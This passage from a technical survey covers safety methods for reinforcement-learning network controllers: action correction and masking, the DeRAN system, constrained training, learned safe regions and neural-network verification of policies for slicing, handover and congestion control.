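The penalties for the two proposals above are about $0.014w$ and $0.064w$, which gives the agent an incentive to request less. In earlier studies reviewed by Markgraf and colleagues, proportional penalties often worked better than constant ones or none. But the penalty also changes the agent's objective, and a large $w$ may make the agent too cautious near a limit.

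The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends logging both the proposed action and the corrected one, and learning values from the one carried out. In its example, a controller divides 100 blocks of radio resources among three slices. A proposed split would give the low-delay slice a delay of 7.8 milliseconds, above its limit of 6, so the software changes the split to 30, 60 and 10. Total throughput may fall, and the agent should attribute the lower figure to the corrected split. Krasowski and colleagues caution that learning from the corrected action may suit algorithms such as Q-learning better than those that learn only from their own policy's recent choices.

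Masking avoids the mismatch because the agent never proposes a forbidden action, but the learning algorithm must also account for the mask. The Q-learning update uses the highest estimated value in the next state. Suppose the estimates are 5 for tilting down and 3 for holding, and the mask forbids tilting down. An update that ignored the mask would use 5 instead of 3, even though the agent can't tilt down in that state. Because the agent never tries the action, experience wouldn't correct the estimate either.

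If the mask is left out of training, an agent that learns to avoid an action where it is forbidden may also become less likely to choose it in unvisited states where it is allowed. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) attributes this to features the neural network shares between states. For example, a tilt agent trained mostly at busy times might almost never tilt down at night. Adding a mask later would block the forbidden actions but would not make the neglected ones more likely. Similarly, if training ignores projection, the corrected policy is not guaranteed to be the best permitted one, according to *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (2020).

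Experiments outside networking suggest which method to try first. In a game with many invalid moves, *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020) found that masking kept working as the number of invalid moves grew, while agents that were only penalized for them sometimes struggled to find even their first reward. Krasowski and colleagues compared all three correction methods on a pendulum and a simulated drone, using five learning algorithms. Every method kept the system safe, replacement gave the best average performance, and adding a penalty helped. Both tasks involve holding a system steady, so the ranking may not apply to dividing capacity among competing slices.

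### DeRAN's readable policies

*Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning*, from May 2026, combines correction with a policy engineers can read. Its system, DeRAN, fits a simpler policy to the decisions of a trained RL agent. The paper applies it to dividing capacity among slices and to deciding when a phone should change cells.

First, experts name a few concepts and list the measurements that belong to each. For slicing, the concepts are demand for mobile broadband ($c_0$), stress on the low-delay slice ($c_1$), slice load ($c_2$) and channel quality ($c_3$). Small neural networks convert the measurements into a value between 0 and 1 for each concept. An engineer can read how the policy uses "stress", but a neural network still calculates the stress value. The researchers check that calculation by measuring how strongly each input affects the result.

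Next, software searches for a short formula that reproduces the agent's output for each slice. It found these for the low-delay slice and for a slice that serves connected machines:

$$z_{\text{delay}} = 1.74c_1 + 1.26c_1^2 + 0.62c_1c_2 - 0.74c_3,$$

$$z_{\text{machines}} = \frac{1}{1.42 + c_0 + c_1} - 0.36\log(1 + c_2) + 0.23c_3.$$

At a load of 0.5, raising the stress from 0.2 to 0.8 adds about 2.0 to the low-delay slice's score. The second formula has terms for the other two slices' needs but includes the machines' own demand only as part of the load. An engineer might want to question this omission before deployment, and it would be hard to spot in the original neural network.

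For handovers, DeRAN produces a table of rules. The software reads it from the top and stops at the first match.

| Condition | Decision |
|---|---|
| New cell's signal is better by more than 0.12, and its load is below 0.47 | Switch |
| Current signal is below 0.32, and new signal is above 0.58 | Switch |
| Service degradation is above 0.50, new signal is above 0.63, and new cell's load is below 0.42 | Switch |
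| Anything else | Stay |

The second rule's two thresholds imply a signal difference of more than 0.26, so the first rule already covers any case where the new cell's load is below 0.47. The second rule therefore matters only at higher loads, and it sets no upper limit on load. Moving a phone to a busy cell may be reasonable when the phone is losing its signal, but an operator can decide whether to allow this when the new cell is nearly full.

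### Rules first, then replay

DeRAN corrects the readable policy's output in two stages. The first uses rules drawn from 3GPP and O-RAN specifications. Each rule tests for a violation and corrects it, for example by rescaling shares to add up to one, moving a value inside its limits or rounding it to a permitted setting. The software applies the rules in order of priority. The paper describes no final check of all the rules together, so engineers would have to ensure that a later correction does not undo an earlier one, as rescaling did in the slice example.

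Whether a slice will meet its throughput or delay target depends on what happens on the radio link, so arithmetic alone cannot determine it. The second stage therefore uses a small neural network to estimate the risk that the corrected action will miss a target over the next few steps. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, DeRAN searches a store of past decisions that met their targets and repeats the action from the one whose concept values are closest to the present ones.

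The researchers tested DeRAN on an indoor 5G network with several cells and 14 smartphones. Each method had five runs of 10,000 decisions, one every half second, or about seven hours per method. For slicing, they also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. A violation means one phone missed its target at one step.

| Version | Reward, relative to the original agent | Throughput violations | Delay violations |
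|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent, no correction | 100% | 7.4% | 1.5% |
| Full DeRAN | 78.2% | 3.6% | 0.6% |
| Without correction rules | 76.3% | 12.0% | 5.9% |
| Without replay | 75.2% | 6.8% | 10.7% |
| Without either | 62.2% | 17.6% | 15.8% |
| Neural network in place of the formulas | 86.8% | 2.9% | 1.8% |

Both stages helped, with the rules mainly preventing throughput violations and replay mainly preventing delay violations. Without them, the readable policy was much worse than the agent it imitated. Full DeRAN had fewer violations than the original agent, but the comparison favours DeRAN because the agent ran without correction. The table doesn't include the original agent with both stages added, which would be the most useful test for an operator who doesn't need a readable policy.

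Even a 3.6% violation rate means about one missed throughput target every second, with all 14 phones connected and two decisions a second. That would be far too many if the target were a hard prohibition.

### Whether a safe decision stays safe

Replay assumes an action that worked in a similar state will work again, but one good outcome is weak evidence for this. In the earlier tilt example, holding an antenna at 10° under low load breaks the coverage rule only if the load then rises. If the load stayed low, a system like DeRAN would store "hold" as a safe decision for that state. An action that fails one time in five has an 80% chance of being stored each time the system tries it.

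DeRAN may also treat states as more similar than they are, because it compares only four concept values, which summarise 12 kinds of measurement from up to 14 phones. The same stress value could come from mild delays on many phones or a severe delay on one, and those cases may need different allocations. In unfamiliar conditions, even the closest stored state may be far from the present one, and the paper describes no maximum distance for a match. The risk estimator is also likely to be least reliable in these conditions.

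The paper also does not describe rechecking the replayed action against the correction rules. The action obeyed the rules when DeRAN first carried it out, but an operator may since have raised a slice's guarantee. Xia and colleagues' system avoids this problem by rechecking a previous action before repeating it. DeRAN could do the same, and could hand over to a baseline controller when no stored state is close enough to the current one. Engineers could also require several good outcomes before treating an action as safe.

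### What correction costs

On slicing, the two correction stages raised DeRAN's reward from 62.2% to 78.2% of the original agent's. The readable formulas account for some of the remaining loss, since a neural network in their place reached 86.8%. On handovers, DeRAN kept 87.1% of the original agent's reward, and a neural network did no better, so using readable rules did not reduce the reward further. The slowest 1% of handover steps had delays of at least 135 milliseconds with DeRAN, compared with 172 for the original agent and 265 for DeRAN without replay.

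The slicing reward combines efficient use of capacity with penalties for missed targets. DeRAN missed fewer targets than the original agent but still earned a lower reward, so it must have used more capacity or missed its targets by larger amounts. The published averages do not show which. An operator might accept using more capacity to miss fewer targets, but if the misses were larger, counting them would overstate DeRAN's safety.

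Correction can remove some of a trained agent's mistakes, although a perfect agent could never gain from having fewer choices. The simulated slicing controller in *FAROS* is another example. A rule forbids the controller from reducing a group's resources in risky conditions, but its agents proposed a forbidden action 16.8% of the time. The full controller replaced 22.6% of all proposals and carried out no forbidden ones. *FAROS* describes this as compliance with a stated rule and does not claim formal safety.

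| Controller | Average reward | Recovered within ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Agents alone | 0.189 | 65.5% |
| Agents with forbidden actions blocked | 0.246 | 80.9% |
| Full *FAROS* controller | 0.278 | 90.6% |
| Fixed rule, no learning | 0.302 | 97.6% |

The simulator's design helps explain these gains. The simulator lowers service quality when a controller reduces resources in a risky state, so blocking those reductions was likely to raise the reward. The full controller also scores actions with the simulator's own equations, an advantage it would not have on a live network.

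The fixed rule, which uses the same warning thresholds as the full controller, performed best. It adds resources when a warning appears and otherwise leaves the settings alone, so it never takes resources away. That works well in this simulator because the three groups do not compete for a fixed total. In a real cell, the rule's requests could soon exceed the available capacity, and software would have to decide which group's share to cut.

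## Teaching an agent limits through costs and data

Shields, fallback controllers and corrections all act on an agent's decisions from outside. Engineers can also build limits into training, so that the agent learns to avoid harmful actions by itself. This doesn't require a list of forbidden actions or a model of the network. However, engineers need to measure the harm each action causes, and the agent has to cause some harm to learn from it.

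### Penalties in the reward

The simplest method lowers the reward whenever the agent breaks a limit. Zangooei, Golkarifard and colleagues gave some of their simulated agents this kind of reward in *Flexible RAN Slicing in Open RAN with Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Every 50 milliseconds, an agent divided a cell's blocks of radio capacity among slices. If every slice met its targets, the reward was the number of blocks left over. Otherwise, it was −1,000 for each slice that missed.

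No simulated cell had more than 270 blocks, so the penalty of 1,000 for a missed target always exceeded what the agent could save in the same step. But the agent weights the penalty by its probability. Suppose a cautious allocation leaves 10 blocks over and never misses a target, while a lean one leaves 40 and misses 2% of the time. The lean allocation's average reward is $0.98 \times 40 - 0.02 \times 1000 = 19.2$, compared with 10 for the cautious one, so the agent chooses the lean one. It would do so up to a risk of about 2.9%. A penalty of 10,000 lowers the acceptable risk to 0.3%. No finite penalty lowers it to zero, and engineers have to find a suitable value by trial and error.

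The shape of the penalty can also affect whether an agent keeps to a limit. The reward in *SafeSlice* gives equal weight to saving capacity and keeping delay low. Its delay score follows an S-shaped curve that falls from 1 to 0 as delay passes the limit. Far above the limit the curve is almost flat, so further delay barely lowers the reward. An agent trained on this reward, with no other protection, used the least capacity of the methods tested but exceeded the long-term delay limit in all four types of test.

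### Letting training set the price

A constrained MDP keeps harm out of the reward and gives it a limit of its own:

$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d.$$

$J_r$ is the expected return, as before. $J_c$ is the expected discounted sum of a cost, which might be 1 in each step where a slice misses its target and 0 otherwise. With a discount factor of 0.99, the weights in the sum add up to 100, so $d = 1$ corresponds to missing the target in about 1% of steps.

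Most training methods combine the two sums in an expression called the Lagrangian:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_c(\pi) - d).$$

For a fixed $\lambda$, this works like a reward with a penalty. The difference is that training also changes $\lambda$. It alternates between improving the policy at the current price and updating the price:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\bigr),$$

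where $\eta$ sets the step size. The price rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while it is below it. Engineers therefore choose $d$, which they can often take from a contract, and training looks for the price that enforces it.

In the example above, suppose the limit is 1% and the reward is the number of blocks left over. The lean allocation saves 30 more blocks but misses the target 2% of the time, so the two allocations are equally attractive when the penalty is 1,500 blocks per missed target. Below that penalty, the agent chooses the lean allocation and exceeds the limit, so the penalty rises. Above it, the agent chooses the cautious allocation and never misses, so the penalty falls. The best policy within the limit would use each allocation half the time, but training may swing between them. The average over training can then meet the limit even though the agent, on a particular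 day, misses twice as often as the limit allows.

In their August 2026 survey, Lu and colleagues conclude from earlier experiments that constrained methods typically satisfy their limits on average, and do so most reliably when the policy has almost stopped changing. They recommend additional safeguards during training and after deployment.

### What an average limit permits

Even a fully trained agent that meets its limit can do serious harm. A 1% limit permits a complete outage for 14.4 minutes a day, and the 5% daily limit in *OnSlicing* permits a longer one. If the 1% limit is an average over 100 cells, one cell could be out of service all day.

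Engineers can write stricter limits on the same measurements. Suppose a slice has a delay limit of 10 milliseconds, and its delay is 5 milliseconds in 95 of 100 measurements and 60 milliseconds in the other five.

| Limit of 10 ms applied to | Result | Met? | Suitable network duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average | 7.75 ms | Yes | Energy use, or targets where a refund makes up for a miss |
| At least 95% of measurements | 95% are within the limit | Yes | Contracts that promise a percentage |
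| The average of the worst 5% | 60 ms | No | Remote control of machines, where long delays do the most harm |
| Every measurement | Five are over the limit | No | Transmit power, guaranteed capacity, routes for emergency calls |

The second limit ignores how bad the worst measurements are, so it would still hold if the five long delays were 600 milliseconds each. The third, called conditional value at risk, accounts for the increase. *Percentile-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning and Reward Based Personalization* (2025) applies the second kind of limit to delay in O-RAN slices. *Risk-Aware Continuous Control with Neural Contextual Bandits* (2023) describes an agent that learns the whole distribution of each constrained quantity, so engineers can choose how much risk to accept. The tests included one on a real mobile network testbed. The second and third kinds of limit need plenty of data,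 because a limit on the worst 5% of outcomes uses only one measurement in 20.

Even a limit applied at every step can be a limit on an average. *SafeSlice* checks the delay for each decision, but that delay is an average across all the slice's users and over a 100-millisecond period. If one user has a delay of 3 milliseconds and another has 15, the average is 9 and the check passes.

### How constrained agents performed

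Zangooei and colleagues tested constrained training on slicing, with one agent for each slice. In their largest simulations, with 12 to 18 slices, the constrained agents missed 50% fewer service targets than the best earlier methods and used 9% more capacity. In smaller simulations, they also compared the constrained agents with similar agents that had the fixed −1,000 penalty. The penalised agents used 16.7% less capacity but missed 43% more targets. This is the closest comparison between a constraint and a penalty, although the two groups also used different learning algorithms. Both groups did well in the simplest simulations.

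The constrained agents still missed targets early in training, even while using all the available capacity. Zangooei and colleagues therefore intend them to train in a simulator or on a testbed before deployment. The agents' discount factor was 0.4, so a missed target a quarter of a second ahead counted about 1% as much as an immediate one. A limit discounted this heavily has little effect on actions whose harm appears minutes later.

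Agents trained with constraints also perform worse when conditions change. In the *SafeSlice* experiments, agents trained on virtual-reality traffic with a delay limit of 10 milliseconds. The researchers then changed the traffic, tightened the limit to 5 milliseconds, or did both. An agent trained with a Lagrangian method performed well only when neither the traffic nor the limit changed, because its policy and penalty weight had both adapted to the old conditions and it could not readjust quickly enough during the test.

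The full *SafeSlice* system, which checks each action's predicted delay before carrying it out, had up to 93.24% fewer violations of the per-decision limit than the methods it was compared with. That result mainly supports checking actions during operation, because the agent with the same reward but no check did badly. The delay predictions were also imprecise, with a typical error of 4.42 on a scale of 0 to 50. That error is almost as large as the tightened limit, and *SafeSlice* did worst in the tests that used that limit.

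Lu and colleagues also describe 2OffRAN, which trains a handover agent on logged data and estimates its performance from logs before deployment, avoiding unsafe exploration. In another of their examples, a coverage rApp accounts for risk and lets operators adjust its caution according to how much they trust the model used in training. This control is useful, but operators need some evidence about the model before they can set it sensibly.

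### Learning which settings are safe

A constrained agent learns one policy, and engineers cannot easily tell from it which other settings would have been safe. *Causal Online Learning of Safe Regions in Cloud Radio Access Networks* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) presents COL, a method that learns the safe settings directly. In a cloud radio access network, much of a base station's processing runs on shared servers, and an operator can change how much computing power each part receives. Too little computing power reduces throughput and increases delays, while too much wastes energy.

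Engineers first write a specification, such as "throughput stays above 5 megabits per second and power below 95 watts for the next 20 measurements". A setting is safe if it meets the specification with probability at least $\delta$. Engineers also supply a causal graph, which records which quantities directly affect which others but not how strongly. The graph for the test network had 220 variables and 367 links. The researchers drew it from their knowledge of the network's configuration and checked that measurements were consistent with it. (*FAROS*, by contrast, looks for such links in its training data.)

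COL then works in two phases:

1. It observes the network without intervening. The causal graph shows when past data are enough to calculate the effect of changing a setting, and which other quantities the calculation must allow for. For example, if operators add computing power whenever traffic is heavy, high computing power will coincide with long delays without causing them.
2. It tries new settings. A statistical model called a Gaussian process estimates each setting's probability of meeting the specification, along with the uncertainty of that estimate. The model assumes that similar settings have similar effects. COL picks a setting it believes safe where a trial would reduce uncertainty most for its cost, applies it, and updates the model.

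If $m(u)$ is the estimated probability for setting $u$ and $\kappa(u)$ is a margin that grows with uncertainty, the settings believed safe are

$$\hat{S} = \{\,u : m(u) - \kappa(u) \ge \delta\,\}.$$

Suppose $\delta$ is 0.8. A setting with an estimate of 0.90 and a margin of 0.05 qualifies, but one with the same estimate and a margin of 0.15 doesn't. A successful trial of the first setting reduces the uncertainty about similar ones, which may then qualify too, so the region grows outwards from the settings the network already uses.

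### What the guarantee covers

Hammar and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $\alpha$, every setting in the estimated region is safe, meaning that it meets the specification with probability at least $\delta$. The testbed experiments used $\delta = 0.8$ and $\alpha = 0.7$. A safe setting could therefore break the specification up to one time in five, and the guarantee allowed up to a 30% chance that the region included settings that broke it more often.

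The proof assumes that observations are independent and come from the same distribution, that the success probability varies smoothly with the settings, and that measurement noise is bounded. It also requires the causal graph to be correct and the effects of a setting to stay the same over time. Several of these assumptions fit network traffic poorly, because one busy minute tends to follow another and demand changes over the day.

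The margin in the proof is also extremely wide. With $\alpha = 0.8$ and only ten observations, it exceeds 100 standard deviations for a modest value of the term that measures how much the data can reveal. Hardly any setting would qualify with a margin that wide, so a practical system would need a narrower one, which the proof would not cover.

### Comparison with constrained agents

The researchers compared COL with two constrained RL methods, constrained policy optimisation (CPO) and PPO-Lagrangian, in a small simulation. CPO limits how far each update can move the policy, while PPO-Lagrangian adjusts the penalty for breaking a limit, as described above. The task was to set the processing power and memory of servers so that response times stayed below 50 milliseconds. One version of the simulated system was steady, and in the other the load gradually increased.

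| Method | Unsafe trials, steady system | Unsafe trials, changing system |
|---|---|---|
| COL | 6 | 20 |
| CPO | 60,342 | 23,412 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 63,272 | 64,293 |

The gap is very large, but COL was mapping safe settings, while the RL agents were looking for a policy that used as few resources as possible. In the steady version, the lowest settings give response times of at least 175 milliseconds, so the reward encouraged the agents to choose unsafe settings. COL also had the causal graph. The comparison is good evidence against letting such agents learn from scratch on a live network, but weaker evidence about how they would perform after training elsewhere.

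The researchers then tested COL on two servers running 5G software, with simulated radio links. They left out the RL methods because 60,000 trials would have taken more than 250 hours, and instead compared COL with a version that lacked the starting estimate from the causal graph. The full method was about ten times as efficient at choosing how uneven the load on two cells must be before a phone moves between them, but the starting estimate made little difference when allocating processing power.

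The initial data explain the contrast. During 168 hours of monitoring, the load threshold covered its whole range, but processing power varied only between 0.6 and 1.0 cores, within a possible range of 0.3 to 3. COL could learn by observation only after somebody had varied these settings. An operator who has kept a setting constant for years has no such data and would have to vary it on the live network or a copy of it.

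### Combining learned limits with written rules

Learned limits are most useful when engineers know what result they want but not which settings produce it. For example, an engineer can specify "delay below 10 milliseconds" but may not know how much processing power this requires on a particular server. A method like COL can learn this through trials if a bad trial affects few users and is easy to undo. Hammar and colleagues suggest using the region it learns to restrict an RL agent, but they have not yet tested this combination.

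Even then, people have to write the cost or specification. When Optus lost its emergency calls, its ordinary measurements looked normal, so an agent trained on them would have registered no cost. Rare failures also take a long time to measure. To show with 95% confidence that one setting fails less than once in 1,000 trials, engineers need about 3,000 trials without a failure. Each trial in COL's processing-power test lasted about five minutes, so testing one setting under one traffic pattern would take 11 days. Evidence from similar settings can shorten the process, but only if the model estimates their similarity correctly.

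Hard prohibitions need a different method. Hammar and colleagues write that setting $\alpha$ to 1 prevents all unsafe trials, but their formula then makes the margin infinite, so no setting qualifies. The rule against removing the last working route for emergency calls needs no trials, because software can check it directly.

When engineers use both, a learned limit should only be able to remove options that the written rules allow:

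$$A_{\text{allowed}}(s) = A_{\text{written}}(s) \cap A_{\text{learned}}(s).$$

An error in the learned limit can then waste capacity or allow an action that the written rules also missed, but it can't override a prohibition. *SlicePlanner* (2026) combines written and learned limits in a simulated cell. It checks proposed slice allocations against the operator's service limits and learned control rules, then checks the result of each change and can undo it. If no action satisfies both the written rules and the learned limit, the system needs a fallback that satisfies the written rules, because the learned limit may be wrong.

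## Proving properties of a trained policy

An agent trained under constraints may still react badly to one particular set of measurements. Engineers can test a million sets and miss that one, because measurements are continuous and their combinations are endless. But once training stops, the policy is a fixed function, and neural-network verification can sometimes prove what it will do over a whole range of inputs. Unlike the logical shields described earlier, verification doesn't need a model of the communications network, only the trained policy and a rule about its outputs. It therefore doesn't show how those outputs affect the network.

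### Bounding and searching the outputs

A tiny invented neural network shows how the calculation works. The input $x$ is recent packet loss, scaled from 0 to 1, and the output $y$ is the change in sending rate:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, 2x), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, 2x - 1), \qquad y = 0.5 - h_1 + h_2.$$

The function $\max(0, \cdot)$ is called a ReLU, and most of the networks in this section are built from it. The rule is that the sender must not speed up when loss is 0.5 or more, so $y$ must not exceed 0 for any $x$ from 0.5 to 1.

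Software can calculate bounds on the network's output for the whole input range at once. Here $h_1$ lies between 1 and 2, and $h_2$ between 0 and 1, so $y$ lies between −1.5 and 0.5. The upper bound is above 0, so the rule remains unproved, although the true value of $y$ is −0.5 throughout the range. The bound is loose because it combines the smallest $h_1$ with the largest $h_2$, which never occur together. Splitting the range tightens the bounds. For $x$ from 0.5 to 0.75, and again for $x$ from 0.75 to 1, $y$ lies between −1 and 0, which proves the rule for the whole range.

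Software can also search for a violation. Each ReLU either outputs zero or passes its input through, and once the software fixes which of these each ReLU does, the remaining calculation is linear. The smallest agents that divide capacity among slices, discussed below, have 64 ReLUs, which gives up to $2^{64}$ combinations, or about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$. Solvers use bounds to discard most of these combinations.

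A check can end in three ways:

- "Safe" means that no input in the range breaks the rule.
- "Unsafe" means that the solver found an input that does, called a counterexample. If the rule above applied from a loss of 0.2, then $x = 0.2$ would be one, because it gives $y = 0.1$.
- "Unknown" means that the solver ran out of time. The rule may hold or fail, so engineers have to treat it as unproved.

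(Some tools answer "SAT" or "UNSAT" instead. Engineers usually ask them whether a violation exists, so UNSAT means safe.)

A wrong answer from a verifier is much worse than no answer. In the field's 2026 competition, a correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, an answer of "unknown" earned none, and a wrong answer lost 150. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call verification an open problem. Network control is one of its easier applications because the agents are small and their inputs are quantities such as delay and loss, which are much easier for engineers to write rules about than the pixels of a photograph.

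### Rules about chosen conditions

*Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) presented whiRL, an early tool for checking network agents. An engineer describes some network conditions and what the agent should do in them, and whiRL looks for a violation. For example, one rule says that Pensieve, the video agent described earlier, should not pick its highest bitrate when the viewer has at most one segment of video stored and recent throughput is at a particular low value.

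whiRL guaranteed some rules and found violations of others. Pensieve could fail to raise the video resolution after a run of fast downloads. Aurora, an agent that sets Internet sending rates, could slow down when there was no packet loss and almost no delay. But the first version could rarely prove a rule about a long series of decisions. Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added a method called k-induction. The software looks for any $k$ consecutive decisions, starting from any state, that all fail to do what the engineer wants. If there are none, the agent can never go that long without doing it.

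With this method, Amir and colleagues proved that Aurora raises its rate at least once in every two decisions while conditions stay excellent. They also proved that it lowers its rate at least once in every five decisions while it is sending at least twice as fast as packets arrive. The first proof took a few seconds and the second about 4.5 hours. Both assume that the conditions persist, and neither accounts for how Aurora's own rate changes would affect the link.

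Proofs can also show that a failure that seems rare is an agent's normal behaviour. whiRL had found cases in which DeepRM, an agent that schedules computing jobs, did not rank waiting as the best action when no processors or memory were free. The second version of whiRL proved that whenever the queue holds identical jobs, DeepRM ranks starting the second job above waiting, however much capacity is free, because training had given it a fixed bias towards one place in the queue.

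The rules still depended on engineers choosing the right conditions to examine. Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, describe earlier work, including whiRL, as checking fixed points. This description is slightly too narrow, since whiRL also accepts ranges, such as any level of free capacity in the DeepRM proof. But their main objection is sound. Nobody knows the best action in advance for most network states, so an engineer can specify the correct action only for a few extreme cases.

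### Comparing two copies of one policy

An engineer who doesn't know how much capacity a slice should get may still know that a tiny change in the measurements should not change the answer much. diffRL, the tool that Zangooei and colleagues built, checks rules of this kind. It gives an input $x$ to one copy of the policy and a slightly different input, $x + s$, to a second copy, then compares their actions:

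$$\forall x \in X,\quad l_i \le s_i \le u_i:\qquad f\bigl(\pi(x),\, \pi(x+s)\bigr) \le d.$$

$X$ is the range of inputs to check. The limits $l_i$ and $u_i$ set how far each input may change, $f$ measures the difference between the two actions, and $d$ is the largest difference allowed. The solver treats both $x$ and $s$ as unknowns, so one check covers every pair of inputs within the limits.

For a robustness rule, every input may move up or down by a small amount $\epsilon$, and $f$ is the size of the change in the action. For a directional rule, only selected inputs move, each in one direction. For example, in the rule that a sender should not speed up as loss rises, only loss may increase, and $f$ is $\pi(x+s) - \pi(x)$. With $d = 0$, this is the congestion rule given earlier. With a larger $d$, the rule is weaker than it looks, because each small rise in loss may increase the sending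 rate by as much as $d$, and several small rises can together produce a large increase.

(The paper's general definition prints this subtraction for a response that should rise, where the order should be reversed. Its congestion-control experiment uses the correct order.)

Agents that choose from a list score every option and take the one with the highest score. diffRL therefore lists the forbidden pairs of choices, such as 1440p video from the first copy and 240p from the second, and uses a solver to check whether each pair can occur. The rule holds only if none can. This step involves no approximation, and the lists are manageable, with 6 pairs for a directional rule on the video agent and 210 for a robustness rule on the largest slicing agents.

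Zangooei and colleagues allowed each of three solvers ten minutes per query. Gurobi, a general optimisation program, represents each ReLU's state with a yes-or-no variable. Marabou works through the ReLU cases by logical analysis. Alpha-Beta-CROWN, which ranked first in the 2026 competition, bounds the outputs, splits the range and discards the parts the bounds settle, as in the invented example.

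The tolerances were generous. The video agent has six bitrates, and the list of forbidden pairs includes only changes of three levels or more. An agent found "safe" could therefore still drop from 4,300 to 1,850 kilobits per second in response to a slight rise in measured throughput. For the slicing agents with 30 allocation levels, a jump of 15 was acceptable.

### Three agents under test

The slicing agents were of the constrained type described in the previous section. They had 19 inputs, including signal quality, recent missed targets and demand from other slices. Two directional rules required an agent not to take more capacity when other slices needed more, and not to take less when its own users' signal got worse. A third rule tested robustness.

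Even with the generous tolerance, some agents broke the robustness rule badly. In one counterexample, changing the inputs by no more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised a slice's allocation from 3 to 29 of 30 units. The cell was almost idle, with few devices and no recent missed targets, so the main harm would be wasted capacity. In a more worrying counterexample, an agent with 15 levels cut a slice from 9 units to 1 when the slice's queues were about half full and it was already missing some targets. Constrained training does not limit how the agent reacts to one small measurement error.

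The jump from 3 to 29 occurred in one of the agents that did best overall, so the share of queries a policy passes is a poor guide to how severe its worst failure is. Deeper networks were not reliably safer. Among agents with 15 levels, the version with three hidden layers had substantially more violations and more unknowns than the version with two.

The congestion controller was a version of Aurora with nine inputs, three measurements from each of the last three steps. A violation was a change of up to 0.01 that turned a clear increase in sending rate into a clear decrease. For robustness, the reverse also counted.

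| Rule | Middle 70% of each input's range | Full range |
|---|---|---|
| More packets acknowledged: do not switch to slowing down | Safe | Unsafe |
| Less delay: do not switch to slowing down | Safe | Unsafe |
| Small change in any input: do not reverse direction | Safe | Unsafe |

The 70% figure sounds like most of the input space, but the restriction applies to all nine inputs at once:

$$0.7^9 \approx 0.04.$$

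The proofs cover about 4% of the volume. Because real measurements cluster, this small region could still contain most of the measurements an agent encounters. However, trimming both ends of each range excludes some ordinary conditions. On an idle link with no packet loss, delay is at its minimum and the share of packets acknowledged is at its maximum, so both measurements lie at the ends of their ranges. Those are also the conditions in which whiRL had found an earlier Aurora agent slowing down.

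An operator could let the agent act only inside the region where the property has been proved and use a conventional algorithm elsewhere. How useful this is depends on how much of the real traffic falls inside that region, which engineers can measure from logs.

Pensieve has 25 inputs. Solvers settled most queries when each input covered 60% or 80% of its range, but left more unresolved as coverage approached 100%. Zangooei and colleagues compared versions of the neural network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. The two earned nearly the same reward throughout training, but solvers left about 45% fewer queries unresolved for the smaller one when checking the rule that more throughput should not lower the bitrate. An operator who wants proofs therefore has a reason to ask for the smallest agent that performs well.

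Using several solvers also helped. Of the queries settled for the larger video agent, about 60% were settled by only one of the two compatible solvers. On Aurora's full ranges, Gurobi found all three violations while the other two solvers ran out of time. An operator with only one of the solvers that ran out of time would have seen "unknown" and might have assumed that nothing was wrong.

### Rewarding an agent for provable behaviour

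A counterexample shows that a policy is faulty but not how to repair it. Engineers can add the counterexample to the training data, but another may lie close by. In *C3*, Yang, Saxena and colleagues (2024) instead ran a verifier during training and rewarded the agent for getting closer to a proof. The project was later retitled *Canopy*.

C3 builds on Orca, an RL agent that adjusts a conventional congestion controller called TCP Cubic. Cubic calculates a window, the amount of data that may be in transit at once, and Orca multiplies it by a factor between a quarter and four. One version of C3 trained with two rules about queuing delay:

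- If recent delays are all in the top quarter of their range, do not enlarge the window.
- If recent delays are all in the bottom quarter, do not shrink it.

At each training step, the verifier divides the delay range in each rule into five parts and bounds the possible changes in the window for each part. It then calculates what share of the output range obeys the rule. Suppose the window could change by anything from −6 to +2 packets when delay is high. Three quarters of that range obeys the first rule, so the score is 0.75. The average score, $r_{\text{verifier}}$, enters the reward:

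$$r = (1 - \lambda)\, r_{\text{Orca}} + \lambda\, r_{\text{verifier}}.$$

The best version used $\lambda = 0.25$. A score between 0 and 1 gives the agent more to learn from than a pass or a fail, but the score is 0 whenever the whole output range breaks the rule. If the range improves from between +100 and +200 packets to between +1 and +2, the agent gets no credit for that large improvement.

Engineers can't assume that a higher reward brings better compliance. When Orca was trained without the extra term, its verifier score fell as its ordinary reward rose, meaning it became less likely to provably obey the rules. But Pensieve's violations mostly declined during training.

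Yang and colleagues trained a separate version of C3 with a robustness rule, under which an error of up to 5% in the measured delay may change the window by no more than 1%. After training, they divided the relevant delay range into 50 parts at every decision and counted the parts for which the verifier could prove that the rule held.

| Rule | Share of parts certified, C3 | Decisions with all 50 parts certified, C3 | Orca |
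|---|---|---|---|
| High delay: do not enlarge the window | 54–69% | 50–66% | 24–44% of parts |
| Low delay: do not shrink the window | 67–75% | 62–71% | 14–43% of parts |
| 5% error in delay: change the window by at most 1% | Up to 81% | 44–70% | Under 5% of decisions |

These shares describe only the range of queuing delays, not the whole input space, because throughput, loss and the other inputs stayed at the values measured at that moment. The first two rules also require nothing when the delay is in the middle half of that range. But the verifier's bounds are loose, so a part of the range without a certificate may still obey the rule.

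The researchers also measured performance on 22 emulated links, including four based on recordings from real networks. Compared with Orca, C3 reduced the 95th percentile of queuing delay by 7–38% on links with small buffers and by 29–78% on links with large ones. It used slightly more of the available capacity on the small-buffer links, but 7.5% less on the recorded links with large buffers. When the researchers added random errors of up to 5% to the delay measurements, capacity use fell by as much as 18% for Orca and by at most 2% for the robust version of C3.

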